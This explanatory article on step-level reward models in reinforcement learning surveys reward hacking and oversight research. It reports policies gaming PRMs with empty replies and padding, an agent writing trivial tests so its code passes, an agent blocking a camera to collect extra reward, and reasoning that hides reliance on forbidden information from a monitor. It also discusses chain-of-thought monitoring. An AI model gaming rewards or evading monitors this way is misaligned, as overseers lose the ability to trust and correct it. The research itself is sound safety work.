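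The mixture's most striking result was 82.5% on AMC23, a set of 40 American competition problems, compared with 60.0% for the answer check. The difference is only nine problems, yet it accounts for 4.5 points of the mixture's 5-point average lead. The mixture also came first with the other two models, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Planning without solving, one giant step, and no steps

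Cheng and colleagues saw three kinds of reward hacking. In one, summing the step rewards produced policies that planned a solution but didn't carry it out. When asked to compute an expression with three trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply, but never substituted any numbers.

Another policy learned to write its whole solution as one step. The program split solutions at blank lines, and in this run it subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts from each step's reward. If that average is 0.2 and a solution's rewards add up to 1, the total after subtraction is 0 for five steps (1 − 5 × 0.2) but 0.8 for one step. The policy therefore stopped leaving blank lines. In one single-step solution, it misplaced a triangle's corner and got the wrong answer. Subtracting a baseline that didn't depend on the number of steps fixed this.

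*ExpRL* (2026) reports a similar loss of step markers, but with a different cause. After training with step rewards and a length-related penalty, many of the policy's answers contained one marker or none. A related model trained without the length penalty kept a wide range of step counts. Step rewards therefore don't necessarily cause this failure, but other parts of the training can reward the policy for leaving its steps unmarked.

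The third failure appeared in every run that used only the PRM, even those that used the minimum. The policy eventually replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. In one run this began at training step 270, when the PRM's reward rose and accuracy dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for "Thank you." can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. They consider this unavoidable with current PRMs and suggest checking some answers, or using a model that writes out its judgement.

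The PRM's training objective probably matters as well as reading order. A PRM trained to find mistakes probably won't penalize a finished answer that makes no claims, but one trained to predict success should score that answer near zero if it can detect that the answer is finished.

Checking answers didn't prevent every collapse. In a run that doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards, the policy began producing long, highly repetitive solutions that passed the answer check at step 361. Accuracy collapsed four steps later. Cheng and colleagues tried using a program to detect repeated text and giving repetitive solutions no reward for a right answer. This hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

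### How well PRMs detect bad steps

A policy in training finds weaknesses by trial and error, but researchers can also look for them directly. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, altered solutions and measured how much the scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which looks for the first error, and a PRM of the same size from Skywork, which predicts success:

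| Alteration | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluent text instead of verifying reasoning. That describes the Skywork model better than the Qwen model, whose score fell steeply when the numbers no longer matched. But the Qwen model's score hardly changed when the question was removed. This suggests that it detects contradictions, since a solution can't contradict a missing question.

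They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With a small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." In this run, they scored each solution by its lowest step score, so the result independently confirms that using the minimum doesn't prevent empty answers.

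Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork-trained policy had learned by rewording its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy. Wording therefore accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest came from the content, but the policy still answered almost no problems correctly, so this doesn't mean its reasoning improved.

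These problems were far too hard for such a small policy, so it had little chance of earning reward by solving them. Cheng and colleagues' larger models improved on easier problems before they began to hack the PRM. The AIME runs show how high a PRM's score can rise without progress, but they probably overstate how quickly hacking starts when the problems better match the policy's ability.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, without training a policy. They inserted redundant restatements, moved steps whose order didn't matter, and added phrases such as "clearly". Here is how often each change raised a solution's score by more than 10%:

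| PRM | Restatements | Reordering | Confident phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The RLHFlow model's low figures are no great recommendation, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness to begin with.

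Shihab and colleagues show why averaging step scores doesn't prevent padding. If a solution has k steps averaging a, and the policy inserts m restatements averaging b, the average changes by

> m / (k + m) × (b − a)

When a solution's score is the average of its step scores, padding raises it whenever the added restatements score higher than that average. For example, adding four easy restatements averaging 0.95 to four steps averaging 0.70 raises the solution's score from 0.70 to 0.825. When the score is instead the lowest step score, an extra step can't raise it unless it changes how the PRM scores the other steps. This may be why Tiwari and colleagues, who used the minimum for the Qwen PRM, found that making solutions wordier hardly changed their scores. However, they lengthened existing steps instead of adding new ones.

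### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that has to ride a bicycle to a goal and gets extra reward for balancing, so it may do best by riding in circles forever. A robot footballer rewarded for getting the ball has a similar incentive not to shoot.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the reward-shaping result to which Cui and colleagues connect PRIME's speed. The developer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as how close the bicycle is to the goal. For moving from s to the next situation s′, the agent earns

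> extra reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This explanation leaves out discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. A cyclist who rides in a circle loses on the way back whatever reward they gained on the way out. If every final situation has a potential of zero, the extra rewards based on potentials can't change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that this holds even if the potentials are wrong or change during training.

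Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any extra reward of another form can make a worse policy come out best in some problem. A developer can rule this out only by knowing more about the problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempt earns the most.

For a language model, a PRM's score for the text so far could serve as the potential. Most methods instead use the score itself as the reward for each step, so the intermediate scores don't cancel when the rewards are summed. A long wrong solution can then get more total reward than a short right one, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

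However, potential-based rewards, the safe form, don't change the average update when training credits each step with everything that follows, because they subtract the same amount, Φ(s), from the return of every step the policy could choose in situation s. Progress measured by the policy itself has the same limitation. Potential-based rewards can still speed up methods that look only a short way ahead.

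The guarantee also depends on how training is implemented. *TACO* (2026) uses differences in potential to train agents that call tools, but it only estimates the potentials and applies the differences through GRPO's normalisation. It therefore presents the theorem as a reason for the design rather than a guarantee. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also examines reward normalisation as one of the modern techniques that can affect whether such guarantees hold.

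Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the best policy under the original reward stays the best. If an answer check gives full reward to lucky guesses, a policy that guesses well therefore remains the best policy. A developer who adds a PRM to discourage lucky guesses wants to change which policy is best, so they have to give up the guarantee and rely on the PRM's scores.

### Comparing the remedies

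Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit what a policy can gain from step scores. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last gets only the reward for a right answer.

For the five-step example, these are the returns under Clip with a threshold of 0.5, under Delta, and under potential-based rewards with potentials of zero at the start and end:

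| Step | Score | Clip | Delta | Potential-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction. The return for each step before the last equals that step's own score, so the policy can't increase it by adding later steps. The policy can still increase its return by writing a step that the PRM overrates, so Delta doesn't have Ng and colleagues' guarantee. Clip never gives a positive reward, which makes padding pointless but encourages the policy to write fewer steps. The reward for right answers has to counteract this pressure.

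Both methods prevented the collapse in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Together they raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the answer check alone. Across six models, the combination changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points relative to the answer check when the models gave their most likely answers, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when they sampled at random. With its rewards bounded, the PRM therefore added little to the answer check in these runs.

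Updating the PRM addresses its mistakes directly and was essential in PRIME. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) pits a generator that changes correct steps into incorrect ones against a PRM that learns to catch them. This should help with convincing false steps, but it is less likely to help with restatements or "Thank you.", because those aren't false. A PRM can learn to reject them only if its training labels also cover whether a step is useful.

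Tying the reward to checked answers discourages both padding and empty replies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which an agent received separate rewards for good behaviour and right answers. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The paper recommends giving the behaviour rewards only when the answer is right.

Applying that rule to step scores would remove their main advantage on hard problems, because the policy would again learn nothing when every attempt fails. It would also still reward a padded correct solution more than a concise one, unless the developer bounded the step scores too. PURE's mixture combines a bound with a few checked answers and still lets the policy learn from failed attempts. It has the best results of the remedies tested against summed PRM scores, though those results come only from models with up to 7 billion parameters.

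## Do step rewards make a model's reasoning safer to rely on?

Step rewards can make a written argument more likely to be sound, which helps people who need the argument itself, such as students or mathematicians. But step rewards don't show that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision. Someone who monitors an agent for misconduct needs to know whether it does, and rewarding the reasoning can make it a less trustworthy record of how the agent decided.

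### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued in 2022 that people could trust an AI system if they divided its task into steps they understood and supervised each one. To find out whether iron supplements help, for example, a system might search for studies, discard the unreliable ones and summarise the rest. They compared this trust to engineers' confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope, which came from understanding its parts and the plan for deploying it, not from watching many similar telescopes succeed.

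Stuhlmüller and Byun object to rewarding results because a measure of results can't fully separate what is good from what seems good. They expect a sufficiently capable system to raise the measure by whatever means is easiest, which might include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. They call having people judge only the steps "safety by construction", because it leaves the system no measure of results to game. Judging steps would also work for questions whose results arrive decades later, such as the long-term effects of a policy.

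They admit that there is strong pressure in the other direction, because training all the parts of a system together for one result nearly always improves that result. But the parts then stop having separate meanings. This is a problem for reasoning models, because a model that writes out ten steps is still a single network. Ought had in mind components for searching and summarising, each trained separately, whereas a PRM supervises only the text that one network produces. Uesato and colleagues warn that this text need not represent the model's internal reasoning.

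Lightman and colleagues, citing Stuhlmüller and Byun, call process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of treating results as a proxy for good behaviour. Their PRM also outperformed their ORM, though only at choosing among finished solutions. They say it is unknown how far that result extends beyond mathematics.

In Uesato and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, models that learned from human-written steps reasoned more soundly, and their mistakes were easier to avoid. For one such model, when a PRM chose the solutions and the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. An ORM gave a similar fivefold reduction for the same model. For a model that had learned from answers alone, the reduction was only threefold. Imitating worked steps therefore seems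 to have made the scores more useful as a warning, while labelling steps for the reward model made little difference.

These experiments provide little evidence about tampering, because a school maths problem has no sensors to corrupt. Uesato and colleagues list avoiding tampering among the benefits of process feedback that still needed experimental support.

### Rewarding each action by a forecast

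Adding step rewards to ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. An early action that corrupts a later evaluation still gets credit for the higher score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because each action earns credit only for its own reward. The foresight comes from an overseer, who forecasts how useful the action will be and includes that forecast in the reward:

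> ordinary reinforcement learning: maximise reward now + expected later rewards
>
> MONA: maximise reward now + overseer's forecast of the action's usefulness

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns reward for passing those tests. It can write thorough tests or trivially easy ones. The overseer thinks the thorough tests are slightly more useful, but the agent's program will pass only 60% of them.

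| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Easy | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals and favours the easy tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, 0.10 for the thorough ones and 0.08 for the easy ones, so it favours the thorough ones. It then trains the second step separately, to pass whichever tests were written. The overseer doesn't have to realise that easy tests are a trick. If both sets of tests earned 0.10, MONA would favour neither, but ordinary reinforcement learning would still favour the easy ones.

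Farquhar and colleagues call this trick a multi-step reward hack, meaning one that needs at least two actions. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single action, such as flattering the user. In the second step, the agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The method relies on the overseer being better at judging single actions than long plans, so developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

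The forecast also must not use what happened after the action. This rules out much of the automatic labelling that PRM developers use, including labels from continuations, which depend on whether later steps reach the right answer. The step-reward training in Uesato and colleagues' experiments was closer to MONA, because it chose each step by that step's own score and people had labelled the steps.

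A MONA step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so it is usually much longer than a line of reasoning and can contain pages of text. MONA is therefore mainly a way to supervise actions. It could make an agent's plans easier to understand, but that would not show that the agent's written reasoning is honest.

### What MONA achieved

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, giving it the same rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning. The first was the test-writing task, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. Another copy of the model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write simple tests that often had the same correct output, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the MONA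 agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this may have affected what it learned.

In the second environment, the agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Agents trained with either method soon avoided nearly all the penalties. But when the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions still depended on nationality. The MONA agent's performance hardly changed, and was about as good as possible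 without using nationality.

The penalty probably didn't cause the ordinary agent's behaviour. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, but the outcome was much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention it. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can approve text that still carries forbidden information, but it doesn't show that training against the monitor produces such text.

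The third environment was a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera detects this and ends the task, but the agent can block the camera and push in a second box for 1 more point. Each move subtracts 0.01 points, so blocking the camera raises the total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning horizon that gave good performance without hacking.

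A fourth environment showed no difference between MONA and ordinary training. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but eventually bid competitively, as they did with MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with their training setup.

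### The price of foresight

MONA's performance depends on what the overseer can foresee. If the overseer's forecast for each action equals the result an expert would achieve by taking over after it, MONA picks the action with the best prospects. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a policy doing this in every situation earns at least as much expected reward as the expert. If the overseer could perfectly forecast the results of the best possible play, the policy would be optimal. MONA can thus do better than imitation, but ordinary reinforcement learning will usually earn more of the measured reward.

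Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback of MONA with move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Top players thought AlphaGo's move was a mistake until later play showed that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have forecast a poor result from it, so a program trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. In Go, the reward for winning is exactly right, so a surprising move that wins must be good. With an imperfect reward, a surprising action may be exploiting an error in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking.

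Using real results to improve the forecasts can bring the hacks back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the usual approval with the result a fixed model achieved when it completed the task. The decisions depended on nationality again, even though the training was still myopic. Asking better forecasters could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might correctly forecast a high reward because they noticed that a rewritten application still revealed nationality. The overseer would then approve the application without knowing why the forecast was high.

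Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined how much depends on the approval. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. This confirms the original comparison but isn't an independent repeat of the full training. Heath then replaced the exact approval with predictions from simple classifiers:

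| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The lack of hacking in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, while the original work used about a million, and ran most settings with a single random seed. Longer training might have restored the performance, the hacking or both.

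The exact approval was also easier to obtain than approval would be in practice. Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath's classifiers learned to predict both intended behaviour and hacking, so their training data had to identify the hacks. MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer can't identify them. The grid experiments show that good approval can train a safe agent, but not how a developer would produce it for a hard task.

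### Reasoning as evidence

Other researchers would leave the reasoning unrewarded. They want to use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to find out what it is doing and why. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A monitor that reads the reasoning may find a plan to cheat even when the finished work looks normal.

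This evidence is useful only if the model has not been trained to make its reasoning look good. Penalising reasoning that looks bad can hide a model's bad intent without removing it. A developer might then see fewer worrying passages but be unable to tell whether the model had become safer.

The argument holds even if the chain of thought leaves out parts of the model's reasoning, because an incomplete record can still reveal something useful as long as training didn't reward its content. But leaving the reasoning unrewarded removes only one cause of misleading reasoning. A model can also learn what people like to read from its pretraining text or from examples of reasoning during fine-tuning.

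### What developers reward

On its alignment blog, OpenAI says that it monitors chains of thought to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour in its leading models and in the agents it uses internally, so it aims to avoid putting "strong optimization pressure directly" on those chains of thought. This aim leaves room for weak or indirect pressure, and OpenAI doesn't claim here that every training run has met it.

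Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' chain of thought to the reward function during training. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research cites Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error did this in about 8% of training episodes for the model Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of training.

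The accidental exposure makes the models' reasoning harder to interpret. If a monitor finds nothing wrong, the model may have had no bad intent or may have learned not to express it. The exposure doesn't prove that the models learned to disguise anything, because the reward may have ignored the reasoning in many of the affected episodes. Redwood Research believes that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's, but doubts that the exposure is the main reason. It adds that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on monitoring reasoning, so protecting the reasoning was not a top priority.

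Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning to the reward function, the chance of finding none in the sample is about 0.02%. If 0.01% do, the chance of finding one is about 1%, so rarer errors need another check. A program can change only the reasoning in an episode and test whether the reward changes. This check can run on far more episodes, and it also shows whether the reward depends on the reasoning.

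Practice can differ even within one model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes several rewards that cover different parts of the model's output:

| Reward | Text it covers | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Final answer or program | Right answers and working code |
| Helpfulness | Final summary | Useful, relevant answers |
| Safety | Reasoning and summary | Text that follows safety guidelines |
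| Language consistency | Reasoning | Words in the intended language |

The developers applied the helpfulness reward only to the summary so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. They applied the safety reward to the whole response because the reasoning could also contain harmful or biased content. They trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. There is a good case for covering the reasoning if users can read it, since it could give them dangerous instructions. But the same reward can make the policy less likely to write down a harmful intention that a monitor could otherwise detect.

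DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model increasingly mixed languages as training continued. Maths performance was about the same with the reward, and coding performance fell slightly. The reward doesn't favour innocent content over suspicious content, so it should encourage the model to hide its intentions less than the safety reward does, but readable reasoning can still be misleading.

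Other developers of downloadable models also put pressure on reasoning. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes a training pipeline that starts with rewards for correctness and format, then gradually adds general tasks scored by reward models. It is unclear how much pressure this puts on agents' reasoning, where monitoring may matter most.

### Valid steps and agreeable steps

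Separating valid steps from agreeable ones resolves much of the disagreement about rewarding reasoning. If a model writes that 5x = 2(3x − 7) implies 5x = 6x − 14, anyone can check the step, and it is valid regardless of why the model wrote it. But if an agent writes that it wants to respect its user's wishes, a grader who sees only the text can tell that the sentence is reassuring, not whether it is true. Rewarding valid algebra with a perfect checker produces valid algebra, but rewarding reassuring sentences may only produce more of them, whether or not they are true.

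In practice, PRM scores depend on wording as well as mathematics, and human labellers can approve a false step because it sounds convincing. A reward meant for validity can therefore also teach a policy to write steps that sound convincing. Where exact rules exist, a program that checks each step against them has less of this problem.

Rewarding valid steps can make a model's written reasoning weaker evidence of how the model reached its conclusion, even if the reward judges every step correctly. For example, a model may remember the answer to a competition problem and then write a flawless derivation of it. A student can still learn from the derivation and a mathematician can still rely on it, but it gives a false impression of how the model found the answer. That matters little for a proof, but it matters a great deal if the model chooses an action for one reason and justifies it with a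 valid argument based on another.

Developers can try to get both benefits by rewarding a separate explanation and keeping the reasoning out of the reward model's input. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward partly does this, since it scores only the summary. An overseer using MONA could also ask the agent to justify each action before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step hacks more likely, because the agent could learn to write persuasive justifications. The separation also doesn't fully protect the reasoning. Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, so what they learn from rewards on their answers may also change how they reason.
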